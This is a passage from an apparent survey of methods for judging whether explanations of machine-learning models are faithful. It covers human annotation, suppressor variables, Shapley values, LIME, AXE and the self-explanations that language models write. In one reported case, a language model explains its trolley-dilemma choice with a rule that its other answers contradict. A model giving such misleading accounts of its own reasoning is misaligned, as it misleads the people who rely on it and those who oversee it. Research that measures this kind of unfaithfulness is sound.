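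Jin and colleagues dispute the premise that plausibility makes a system more trustworthy, arguing that it leads users to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. They also prove that if plausibility is unrelated to whether the model is right, people who use it to decide when to accept the model's answers can't outperform both the model alone and their own unaided judgment. This is a strong objection to using explanations to persuade people, but it doesn't apply to using annotation only to test explainers in the laboratory.

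The fourth premise is that human explanations are the natural ground truth because we judge each other's explanations that way. Jin and colleagues object that models don't decide as people do, and they compare an explainer to a microscope, which should show what is there. A defender of the stand-in argument already accepts that human evidence is not, by definition, the model's evidence, and needs only a large overlap between the two.

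According to the fifth premise, a plausible explanation shows that the model has learned good features. Jin and colleagues partly agree, but they credit the model rather than the explainer. *BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for graph networks, likewise uses agreement with human rationales to test the network and other measures to test the explainer. If researchers compare several explainers on one fixed model, however, the differences in score must come from the explainers. Jin and colleagues argue that choosing the highest scorer is then harmful because it produces more misleading explanations, which they define as plausible explanations of wrong predictions.

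A test of this on brain scans used five networks that differed only in their random starting values. The networks graded tumours with an average accuracy of 89.5%, and 16 explainers produced heat maps for the networks' 370 predictions. Plausibility was the share of the highlighting inside a person's outline of the tumour. The explainers with higher average plausibility did produce a higher percentage of misleading explanations.

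A defender has two good replies. First, the result is close to automatic, because the model's errors are fixed and an explainer that highlights the tumour more often in general will probably also do so more often when the model is wrong. Second, an explanation that is misleading in this sense may have perfect fidelity, since a network can rely on the tumour and still grade it wrongly. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their 16 explainers differed in fidelity. The same tendency appeared among five of the more faithful ones, but that was too few for a statistical test. The data are a reason not to choose explainers for doctors by plausibility alone, but they don't show whether doing so would lower fidelity.

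If plausibility scores reflected a general ability to identify the evidence models use, explainers that scored well on one task should score well on another. But across 12 explainers, the scores for brain tumours and knee injuries were only moderately correlated, which is harder for the defender to explain. The knee networks, however, were right only 69.8% of the time, well below the accuracy that the argument requires.

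The last premise is that plausible explanations indicate correct predictions. In an earlier study of two medical tasks, the same group found no significant difference in plausibility between explanations of correct and incorrect predictions. This is strong evidence against using plausibility to catch errors, but it has little bearing on the stand-in argument, which already excludes incorrect predictions.

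### Whether plausibility and fidelity rise together

The best evidence for using human annotation as the reference comes from Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*. They ranked four explainers by F1 against known motifs, and again by a score that uses only the model and combines two tests much like comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The two rankings were identical on all three datasets with known motifs. The networks were about 98% accurate on these datasets, so the argument for annotation should hold here. However, with only four explainers, the rankings would match by chance on a single dataset once in 24 times.

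Longa and colleagues tested twelve explainers on eight types of network and got a more mixed result. On all four of their graph-classification datasets, the type of network that was hardest to explain was the same whether measured by plausibility or by fidelity. But the type with the best single explanation was the same under both measures on only one dataset.

Agreement with human annotation and fidelity are even less closely related in large language models. Brandl and Eberle asked four models to classify texts and then list the words that supported the answer. They compared these self-explanations with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces a prediction back through the network to the input. On English film reviews, three of the models' self-explanations agreed with human annotations at a kappa of 0.53 to 0.60, while the traced explanations showed almost no agreement. Yet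 masking the words chosen by either method reduced the models' confidence by similar amounts.

Fayyaz and colleagues found a starker example. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2 barely used the e-SNLI sentences, and masking every word in them changed its answer only 0.34% of the time. Yet when the researchers gave the model the correct label and asked which words supported that label, its choices matched human annotations with an F1 of 0.51. The F1 was the same after fine-tuning, when the model did depend on the sentences. The third step of the argument therefore fails. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, so it can mark the words a person would mark without drawing on whatever produced its answer.

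Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, looked for a relation between plausibility and a measure of the model's internal workings. They used 2,762 sentences from American news outlets, half of them biased, from the BABE dataset. Experts had marked the words responsible for the bias, an average of 1.72 per biased sentence. They trained base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa as classifiers, each once in the standard way and once with a penalty when the model's attention departed from the experts' marks.

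They measured plausibility by the AUROC of three attention-based explainers, and fidelity by circuit retention. To compute retention, they masked the words that the experts had marked, then restored the 30 most influential attention heads (the components that compute attention weights) to their values for the original sentence. Retention is the share of the original gap in predicted probability between biased and unbiased sentences that this restoration recovers.

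| Model | Training | Best AUROC | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | standard | 0.583 | 0.57 |
| BERT-base | with penalty | 0.566 | 0.57 |
| BERT-large | standard | 0.621 | 0.92 |
| BERT-large | with penalty | 0.535 | 0.41 |
| RoBERTa-base | standard | 0.687 | 0.29 |
| RoBERTa-base | with penalty | 0.674 | 0.49 |
| RoBERTa-large | standard | 0.620 | 0.07 |
| RoBERTa-large | with penalty | 0.661 | 0.03 |

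Chen and colleagues found no consistent relation between agreement with experts and retention. With standard training, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large agreed with the experts almost equally well, but retention was 0.92 for one and 0.07 for the other. The rank correlation across the eight rows is about −0.3, which is too weak to be meaningful with so few models.

The study shows that neither score can replace the other, but it is weak evidence that plausible highlights are unfaithful. Retention depends on whether a model's computation is concentrated in a few heads, and a highlight could be accurate even if the computation is spread over hundreds. The ratio is also unstable when the original gap is small. For BERT-large with standard training, the gap was 0.016, compared with 0.306 for BERT-base.

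Dembinsky and colleagues tested the relation by changing how networks were trained. Some methods rewarded a network when its heat maps stayed on the clothing. These raised the share of highlighting on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with randomly assigned shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures with the background removed raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, with smaller gains in plausibility. It also often lowered fidelity, which they measured by altering the highlighted regions and recording the effect on the output.

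In one case nearly everything improved except fidelity. The colored square had matched the clothing in 95% of training pictures, and a combination of the methods made the network rely less on the square and more on the clothing. The heat maps also shifted towards the clothing, but apparently by more than the network's reliance had, so they understated how much it still responded to the square. The network that had not been trained for plausibility could have heat maps that highlighted the square, which looked wrong but were highly faithful.

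## The view that an explanation must also be true to the data

Annotators mark what they believe makes a label correct, and they can be mistaken. Researchers can instead check whether a feature has any statistical relation to the label. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue that an explanation has to take such relations into account. People want explanations to help them find faults in a model or its training data, discover relations in nature, such as genes linked to a disease, and decide what to change to get a better outcome. According to Haufe and colleagues, each of these purposes requires information about the process that generated the data, so a description of the model function alone isn't enough.

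### Features that help without being informative

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) describes a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. In its simplified model, the blood glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise. That morning's breakfast is unrelated to whether the patient has diabetes, but it greatly affects how the reading should be interpreted. Under this model, a reading of 130 makes diabetes almost certain after 20 units of carbohydrate and very unlikely after 100, because the larger breakfast accounts for the high reading.

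The carbohydrate intake is a suppressor variable, a feature that is unrelated to the quantity to be predicted but that a model uses to remove noise from a related feature. Haufe and colleagues believe suppressors are common in real data. If a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, age can still be a suppressor, because normal blood pressure depends on age. In photographs, the lighting or the weather may be a suppressor.

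Two small examples show how much a good model can depend on a suppressor. In Example A, the target Y is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Feature X₁ is Y plus noise, and X₂ is only noise, so X₂ contains no information about Y. The two noise terms have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, so X₂ does contain information about the noise in X₁. The best linear classifier has weights in the ratio 1 to −c·s₁/s₂. If c is 0.8 and the noise terms are equally large, the weights are about (0.78, −0.62) when scaled so that their squares add up to 1.

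Suppose Y is −1 and both noise terms are 1.5. X₁ is then 0.5, and a classifier that used only X₁ would wrongly predict 1. The best classifier computes 0.78 × 0.5 − 0.62 × 1.5, which is −0.54, and correctly predicts −1. If both noise terms have a standard deviation of 1, using X₂ lowers the error rate from about 16% to about 5%.

In Example B, the suppressor X₂ is the only noise. X₂ and Y are independent, and X₁ = Y − X₂. The model X₁ + X₂ recovers Y exactly, giving X₂ the same weight as X₁ even though only X₁ is related to Y.

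### The statistical association property

A feature-attribution method has the statistical association property (SAP) if it gives importance only to features statistically associated with the target. A nonzero score for feature Xⱼ must imply that Xⱼ and the target Y are not independent. Haufe and colleagues consider this property necessary for all three purposes, but not sufficient.

Many popular methods lack the property. The gradient of a linear model is its weights, so a gradient method credits X₂ in both examples. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out how a range of explainers would behave in Example A and found that most would credit X₂. One of these was LIME, which fits a simple model to the original model's outputs near one input. Looking only at the highest scores wouldn't help, because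 X₂ can have a larger weight than X₁. If s₁ is three times s₂ and c is 0.8, the weight on X₂ is 2.4 times the weight on X₁.

The Pattern method is an exception. It scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In Example A, the covariance of X₂ with the output is zero, because the classifier has removed the noise that X₂ measures.

Explanations can be misread in serious ways. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a disease that is equally common in both sexes but is diagnosed using a marker whose normal level differs between them. A model can diagnose the disease more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A clinician who learned that sex was important to the model might wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of the disease.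 A researcher could make a similar mistake about a brain region that an explainer highlights for a neurological disorder.

An explanation that isn't true to the data also makes it harder to diagnose the model. A watermark on a photograph is a shortcut if it appears more often with one class. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a watermark unrelated to the class can be a suppressor if it overlaps the object, since a good model might use it to separate the object from the watermark. An explainer could highlight the watermark in either case, but only the shortcut is a reason to distrust the model.

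However, the SAP is too strict as a general requirement. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent, each is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and Y is their product. Neither feature alone is associated with Y, so a method with the SAP must give both a score of zero, although together they determine Y. Martin and Haufe use a similar example to argue that researchers can't assess features one at a time. The SAP also may not be necessary for choosing interventions, because changing the sign of X₁ in this example always changes the sign of Y.

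Martin and Haufe's own method measures what can be learned about Y from a feature when the other features are set by intervention rather than observed. It assigns importance to both features in the product example but none to carbohydrate intake. However, it requires a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that a valid graph is usually difficult to obtain and often requires expert knowledge.

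The SAP is also less informative when a suppressor is slightly related to the target, which Wilming and colleagues expect to be common in real data. Any score for that feature then satisfies the property, and they admit that the correct score is unclear.

### Changing the world and changing an input field

The weights in Example B make the model's dependence on X₂ look more obvious than it is. Suppose Y and X₂ are both 1, so X₁ is 0 and the output is 1. If something in the world raises X₂ to 3, X₁ falls to −2, because it equals Y − X₂, and the output stays at 1. If someone instead edits only the X₂ field in the computer, X₁ stays at 0 and the output rises to 3.

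| | X₁ | X₂ | Model's output | True Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ changes in the world | −2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the X₂ field changes | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Neither change affects Y, so X₂ would be a useless target for treatment. Haufe and colleagues add that the model's output in this example is statistically independent of X₂, and they question what it means for a model to "use" such a feature. In Example A, a change in the shared noise could alter the output, but the output would not follow Y as a result.

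Ablation tests, such as comprehensiveness, change only the input field. If researchers replace X₂ with its average of 0 in Example B, the output falls from 1 to 0, which is wrong. In Example A, with noise of standard deviation 1, replacing X₂ with 0 raises the error rate from about 5% to about 16%, and shuffling its values across cases raises it to about 22%. An explanation that cites X₂ therefore scores well on the test. Haufe and colleagues conclude that ablation tests have the same defect as the explainers they are meant to evaluate.

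Whether this is a defect depends on what we are testing. The classifier would do worse without X₂, so the test gives the right result for the classifier. It misleads only if we take a high score to mean that X₂ is related to the target.

### Two ways to calculate Shapley values

The same conflict arises with Shapley values, one of the most popular ways to explain predictions. They come from game theory, where they are used to divide a group's winnings among its players. To explain a prediction, we start with no features known and reveal them one at a time, recording how much each changes the model's expected output. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders.

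The calculation requires an expected output when some features are still unknown. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways to get it. The interventional way fills in the unknown features from their usual distribution, ignoring any relation to the known ones. The observational way fills them in with values that are likely given the known features.

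Take the model f = x₁, which does not use its other feature, x₂. Both features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. We want to explain the prediction for the input (1, 1).

| Known features | Expected output, interventional | Expected output, observational |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The only difference is in the third row. If we know that x₂ is 1, we should expect x₁ to be about 0.8, but the interventional calculation does not use that information.

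With interventional values, x₁ raises the expected output by 1 whether we reveal it first or second, and x₂ never changes it, so the Shapley values are (1, 0). With observational values, x₁ adds 1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, for an average of 0.6. x₂ adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, for an average of 0.4, even though the model doesn't use it. Similarly, if dull films tend to get low ratings, observational values would give the word "dull" some of the credit for model R's prediction, although R uses only the rating.

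Interventional values also have a drawback, because they evaluate the model on combinations of features that may never occur. The interventional and observational value functions agree only when the features are independent, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Chen and colleagues argue that neither is best in general. They recommend interventional values to people who want to be true to the model, and observational values to those who want to be true to the data.

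Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with health-survey records for 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Interventional values gave body mass index no importance, while observational values gave it some because it is correlated with features the model did use. They suggest that observational values could help detect bias when a model has no direct access to a sensitive feature such as race but can infer it from others. However, the observational result is false as an account of which features the model used.

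To illustrate being true to the model, they trained a logistic regression on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict whether borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This result is nearly guaranteed mathematically, because in a linear model the interventional value of a feature is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the model's score changes when we set the feature to the average. The experiment also measured only the predicted risk, and as Haufe and colleagues would point out, an applicant who changes a field on the form may be no more likely to repay.

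Chen and colleagues illustrated being true to the data with gene-expression measurements from patients with leukaemia. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would want the observational ranking, because a gene the lasso ignored might be the real cause.

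Chen and colleagues also recovered more of the true genes with interventional values when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. This worked about as well as switching to observational values, but fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for the observational values took six hours on a laptop. So by choosing a more suitable model, a scientist can sometimes learn about the data from an explanation that is true to the model.

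Being "true to the data" in this sense is also different from having the SAP. In Example B, let Y and X₂ follow independent normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose X₁ is 0, X₂ is 1 and the output is 1. The interventional values for (X₁, X₂) are (0, 1), which give the suppressor all the credit. The observational values are (0.5, 0.5), which still give it half. Wilming and colleagues found that both kinds credit the suppressor in Example A as well. Observational values reflect how the features are related, but they still divide up the model's output, which depends on the suppressor.

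### Explaining the task and explaining the classifier

Researchers who study graph networks face a similar choice about which label's probability to track when they calculate one of their fidelity scores, which resembles comprehensiveness. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) uses the label the model originally predicted, while *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) uses the true label.

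The choice between the predicted label and the true label matters when the model is wrong. Suppose a network gives a harmless molecule a probability of 0.9 of being toxic, and this falls to 0.3 when we remove the atoms the explanation cites. The score is 0.6 if we use the predicted label, which is good for an explanation that found the source of the error. If we use the true label, the score is −0.6, because the probability of "harmless" rises from 0.1 to 0.7. Amara and colleagues avoid the negative sign by taking absolute values, which makes the two scores equal if there are only two labels. With more labels, the scores can still differ, because removing the atoms might shift probability from one wrong label to another without changing the probability of the true label.

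Amara and colleagues also propose a score that depends even more on the data. They remove the cited links from the training and test graphs, train the network further on what is left, and measure its accuracy. If the accuracy stays high, they judge the links uninformative. Suppose we did this to a network that classified film reviews by their ratings, as R does. With further training on reviews without ratings, it might learn to use the prose instead, and its accuracy would barely fall. We would then judge the ratings uninformative, even though the original network relied only on them.

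*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) formally defines what it means to explain the task and to explain the classifier. Explaining the task means finding a small part of each graph such that the rest adds little information about the true label. Explaining the classifier means the same thing, but with the classifier's output in place of the true label. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. For example, a classifier that gives the same answer to every input is trivial to explain, however complicated the task.

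Zheng and colleagues prove that the targets converge as classifiers become more accurate. Let ζ be the most information that the rest of the graph holds about the classifier's output, ε the classifier's error rate and k the number of labels. The rest of the graph then holds at most

ζ + h(ε) + ε log(k − 1)

about the true label, where h(ε) = −ε log ε − (1 − ε) log(1 − ε). With two labels the last term is zero. A classifier with a 5% error rate adds about 0.29 bits to the bound, and one with a 1% error rate adds about 0.08, when a label with two possible values holds at most one bit. They also prove a result in the other direction for tasks with two labels.

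This gives some support to researchers who test explainers on accurate networks and use the true label. But the theorem concerns information, and part of a graph may predict the output without being what the network used. The proof also assumes that if the explanation of one graph appears inside another graph, it is the explanation of that graph too. Redundant evidence breaks this assumption. For model W, "dull" explains one review and "wooden" explains another, so the explanation of a review with both words would have to be "dull" alone and also "wooden" alone.

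A simple precaution is to report one score for how well an explanation supports the true answer and another for how far it preserves the original model's performance. *RAW-Explainer* (2025) does this for networks that fill in missing facts in a database.

### The reply from the model-only view

Someone who holds that fidelity concerns only the model can reply that Haufe and colleagues are asking a different question. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) show in *FADO* why the two questions need different rankings. If a disease causes a symptom, a model may rely heavily on the symptom to predict the disease, but treating the symptom won't cure the disease. Conversely, if X₁ affects Y only by changing X₂, a model given X₂ may rely little on X₁, even though changing X₁ would change Y. Their method, FADO, estimates the effects of such changes directly from a table of data. It doesn't explain any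 particular predictive model, so the question of fidelity to one doesn't arise.

The SAP also doesn't settle the question about interventions. A symptom is associated with its disease, so an explanation from a method with the SAP could still lead someone to treat the symptom instead of the disease.

The reply is right about what fidelity means. Whether X₂ is associated with Y depends only on the data, so in Example B the answer is the same for the models X₁ + X₂ and X₁ alone, although only the first uses X₂. A test that can't distinguish these models doesn't measure fidelity, for the same reason that overlap with human annotation doesn't. In their study of linear data, Wilming and colleagues define one set of features that influence the model and another of features related to the target, and they put the suppressor in the first set. Haufe and colleagues accept that there can be several kinds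 of correct explanation. One of their examples is a developer who wants to know every feature a model uses in order to delete the rest. An explanation that left out the suppressor would lead the developer to delete a feature the model needs.

The reply works less well when people want to know why a model uses a feature. In Example B, the model X₁ + X₂ removes noise. If the features were instead independent and Y were their sum, the same model would combine two pieces of information about Y. The function is identical in both cases, so we have to look at the data to learn which role X₂ plays. Even the interventional values depend on the data as well as the function. For the model f = x₁ and the input (1, 1), the value for x₁ would have been 0 if the average of x₁ had been 1 instead of 0.

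This matters when a regulator asks whether a hiring model treats men and women differently. As Haufe and colleagues point out, the model may use an applicant's sex to remove its effect from another feature. An explanation that cites sex would then be accurate, but the regulator would probably take it as evidence of discrimination. Jacovi and Goldberg's revised definition would count that against the explanation, because the definition requires the model to behave as people would naturally take the explanation to mean. The regulator could learn more by running the model on real applications and comparing its outputs for men and women who are equally good at the job. If the model used sex only to cancel its effect elsewhere, as X₁ + X₂ does with X₂, the outputs for the two groups would be the same.

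## The view that a faithful explanation is one that predicts the model

Some researchers hold that an explanation is faithful if someone who has it can predict what the model will do on other inputs. Many papers call this property simulatability. These researchers judge explanations by the model's behaviour, much as a regulator can compare a hiring model's decisions for men and women without learning how the model works.

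This standard needs no annotation, because predictions are checked against the model's own outputs, and it applies to any explanation that a person or a program can read. It is also close to what users want. Rawal and colleagues cite several user studies which found that, to be useful in practice, explanations must above all help people predict the model. For example, a doctor who can tell when a diagnostic model will go wrong knows when to overrule it. But this view conflicts with that of Jacovi and Goldberg, who warned against inferring fidelity from how well people perform with an explanation's help.

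### Explanations that imitate the model

The oldest version of the test is Craven and Shavlik's, which measures how often a decision tree and a network give the same answer. The test works because a tree can make predictions. Subhash and colleagues point out that a list of attribution scores can't make predictions by itself.

LIME gets around this by taking its scores from a small model that does make predictions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, argue that a simple model can seldom match a complex one everywhere, so it should at least match near the input we want to explain. For a text, LIME deletes random sets of words, runs the original model on each altered version, and fits the simple model to the results. It chooses the explanation

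ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the original model, x is the input, and G is the set of simple models we allow, such as linear models that add up a weight for each word. πₓ(z) measures how close an altered version z is to x. L measures how badly g imitates f near x. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which for text is zero if g uses at most K words and infinite if it uses more. The loss itself is a weighted squared error:

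L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The list z′ records which of the original words remain in z. The weight πₓ(z) is exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance between texts and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.

For model R, LIME can reach a loss of zero, because "0.5, plus 0.45 if the rating is present" is already a linear model. Model W is harder to fit. There are four versions of the review, with "dull" and "wooden" each kept or deleted. If we weight them equally, the best linear model starts at about 0.61 and adds 0.225 for each word kept.

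| Words kept | Model W | Best linear model |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| one of them | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| both | 0.95 | 1.06 |

The explanation correctly gives the words equal importance, but it doesn't show that either word is enough on its own. It also predicts an impossible probability for the full review. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even near the input. They suggest estimating the explanation's error on the altered versions and reporting it to the user.

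An explanation that imitates a model can still reveal a lot about it. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of test posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". An annotator was unlikely to have marked "Posting" as evidence, but it appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

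A good match on some inputs doesn't guarantee a good match on others. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) found that simplified versions of networks behaved like the originals on familiar kinds of data but matched them less closely on new kinds, such as code in programming languages absent from training, where the simplified versions often did worse. *Faithful to What?* (2025) found that, even without new kinds of data, linear stand-ins closely matched the outputs of neural networks but predicted the real target less well than the networks did. In some cases they did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. A stand-in can therefore reproduce most of what a network does but miss the part that makes it accurate.

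### Predicting from the cited features

Rawal and colleagues' metric, AXE, extends the idea to attribution scores from any explainer. AXE uses only real data points and the model's outputs for them, because Rawal and colleagues want to avoid running the model on artificial inputs, as LIME and ablation tests do.

1. For one data point, pick the n features with the largest scores in its explanation, whether positive or negative.
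2. Ignore all other features, and find the k data points closest to it on those n.
3. Predict the model's output for the point from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Repeat for every data point, and report how often the prediction matches the model's actual output.

AXE doesn't use the correct labels, so an explanation of a wrong prediction can get a perfect score. Researchers who don't want to choose n can repeat the procedure for every possible value and combine the results.

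In Rawal and colleagues' example, the data form four clusters, centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the model answers 1 whenever X₁ is positive. If an explanation for the point (2, 2) cites X₁, the point's neighbours all have X₁ near 2, the model answered 1 for all of them, and the score is close to 1. If the explanation cites X₂ instead, the neighbours come from both upper clusters, the model's answers are split, and the score is about 0.5. An ablation test works less well here because a small change to X₁ doesn't take it below zero, so X₁ looks as irrelevant as X₂, while a large change may produce a point unlike any in the data. Rawal and colleagues also report that AXE detected every set of explanations they had doctored to hide a model's discrimination.

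The weakness of AXE is that a feature can predict the model's output without having influenced it. The model f = x₁ ignores x₂. Suppose it answers 1 when x₁ is positive, and the two features have a correlation of 0.8, as in the earlier Shapley example. The features then have the same sign about 80% of the time, so with many data points, an explanation that cites x₂ would score about 0.80.

In that case x₁ would at least score higher, but a feature the model never reads can also score higher than one it uses. Suppose a lender's model adds up three independent measures of an applicant's finances, equally variable and normally distributed, and approves the loan if the total is above average. The lender's records also contain a credit score that another company calculated from the same three measures, with a little noise, but the model never reads it. With n = 1, an explanation that cites the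 credit score would score close to 1, while one that cites any one of the real inputs would score about 0.70. With n = 3, an explanation that cites all three real inputs would do only about as well as one that cites the credit score.

Giving the credit score a high mark is reasonable if we want to know which feature best predicts the lender's decisions. But American credit law requires an explanation to name the factors the lender actually scored, and by that standard this explanation is false.

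### Predicting from a written explanation

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, apply the predictive standard to the explanations that language models write of their own answers. A model answers a question, for example whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and a slightly different question, and guesses how the first model will answer the new one. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. Their measure, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is

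NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The denominator is the largest improvement possible. If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the NSG is 0.30. The same gain from a starting accuracy of 0.85 would give an NSG of 0.60. An NSG of 1 means that predictions became perfect, 0 means that the explanations made no difference to accuracy, and a negative value means that they reduced it.

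Mayne and colleagues call the second question the counterfactual. Changing one detail at a time can't show whether an explanation captures how details work together, and random edits can produce nonsense. A question too different from the first may depend on facts the explanation doesn't cover. If a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram, we still can't predict whether the model would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because we don't know what weight it would give for the bill. Mayne and colleagues therefore used real records from seven datasets on health, business and ethics, rewritten as short descriptions, and paired records that differed in at most two features. They took 1,000 pairs from each dataset.

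The study tested 18 models released in 2025, from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and averaged the results over five predictors. Explanations improved prediction accuracy for every model. The NSG ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, and the gain in accuracy ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Larger Qwen models had a higher NSG, but there was no clear trend among the proprietary models.

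Some results were much worse than the averages. Across models, the NSG was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%. Some of the shortfall is due to randomness, since nobody can perfectly predict a model that gives different answers to the same question. But for Qwen3-32B, always guessing the model's most common answer to each question would have scored 77.8%, while its explanations achieved 35.6%.

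Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. Among the ten models for which they list the share of such explanations, it ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that it preferred not to intervene when the numbers were equal. With the sexes swapped, it swerved into the men, so the explanation clearly did not describe the rule it followed. In other cases, the label may be too harsh, because the definition doesn't require that any predictor would have guessed right without the explanation.

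### What the gain consists of

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even if it didn't come from the model being predicted. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

| Family | NSG, own explanations | NSG, another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
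| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the other column matters more for fidelity, because it shows that explanations written by a model with no access to the first one's workings still provided 88% to 95% of the gain.

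This doesn't make the explanations false. Language models may rely on much the same features of a patient's record, in which case an outsider can guess the reasons correctly. But without an explanation, the predictors expected a change too often. When the first model had kept its answer, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a switch 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% of the time with it. Mayne and colleagues rightly count this as correcting an error, but a text that only made the original answer sound well supported could have had some of the same effect without giving the real reasons.

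The evidence about self-knowledge is conflicting. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own and each other's behaviour. Each model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did after training on the same data. Both this result and Mayne and colleagues' could be right, because Karvonen, Ong and colleagues' models gave yes-or-no predictions after training, while Mayne and colleagues' models wrote free-form explanations without such training.

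### The score changes with the reader

Overlap with annotation fails as a measure of fidelity because it stays the same when the model changes. Predictive success is also flawed, since the score changes with the choice of predictor even when the model and the explanation are fixed.

In Mayne and colleagues' data, explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy as a predictor from 65.0% to 76.9% (an NSG of 34%) and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2% (an NSG of about 23%), though the Gemini sample was smaller. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also found that explanations helped a weaker predictor more. On yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, explanations improved a weaker judge's accuracy by about 0.30 on average and a stronger judge's by about 0.15. Human participants also predicted the model better with explanations. When Karvonen and colleagues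 trained models to explain their own behaviour, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

Averaging over several predictors helps, and rankings are steadier than scores. Mayne and colleagues' five predictors agreed fairly well on which models explained themselves best, with a coefficient of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the predictors may agree only because they share the same tendencies.

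Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, show how much such habits can help a predictor. They asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, and balanced the test so that the classifier was wrong half the time. A predictor that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Predictors that were given only a description of the task and the names of the classes scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Explanations added little. When the task was to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart, one explanation linked "dentist" to words such as "teeth", and another contrasted it with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor". Both led to an average score of 0.712.

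Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" stops predictors from solving the task directly, but the best-scoring explanation was then one that only revealed which name each label stood for and gave no information about how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation as a baseline, and testing more heavily on the classifier's errors, where its behaviour is most distinctive.

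### The counterfactual that separates R from W

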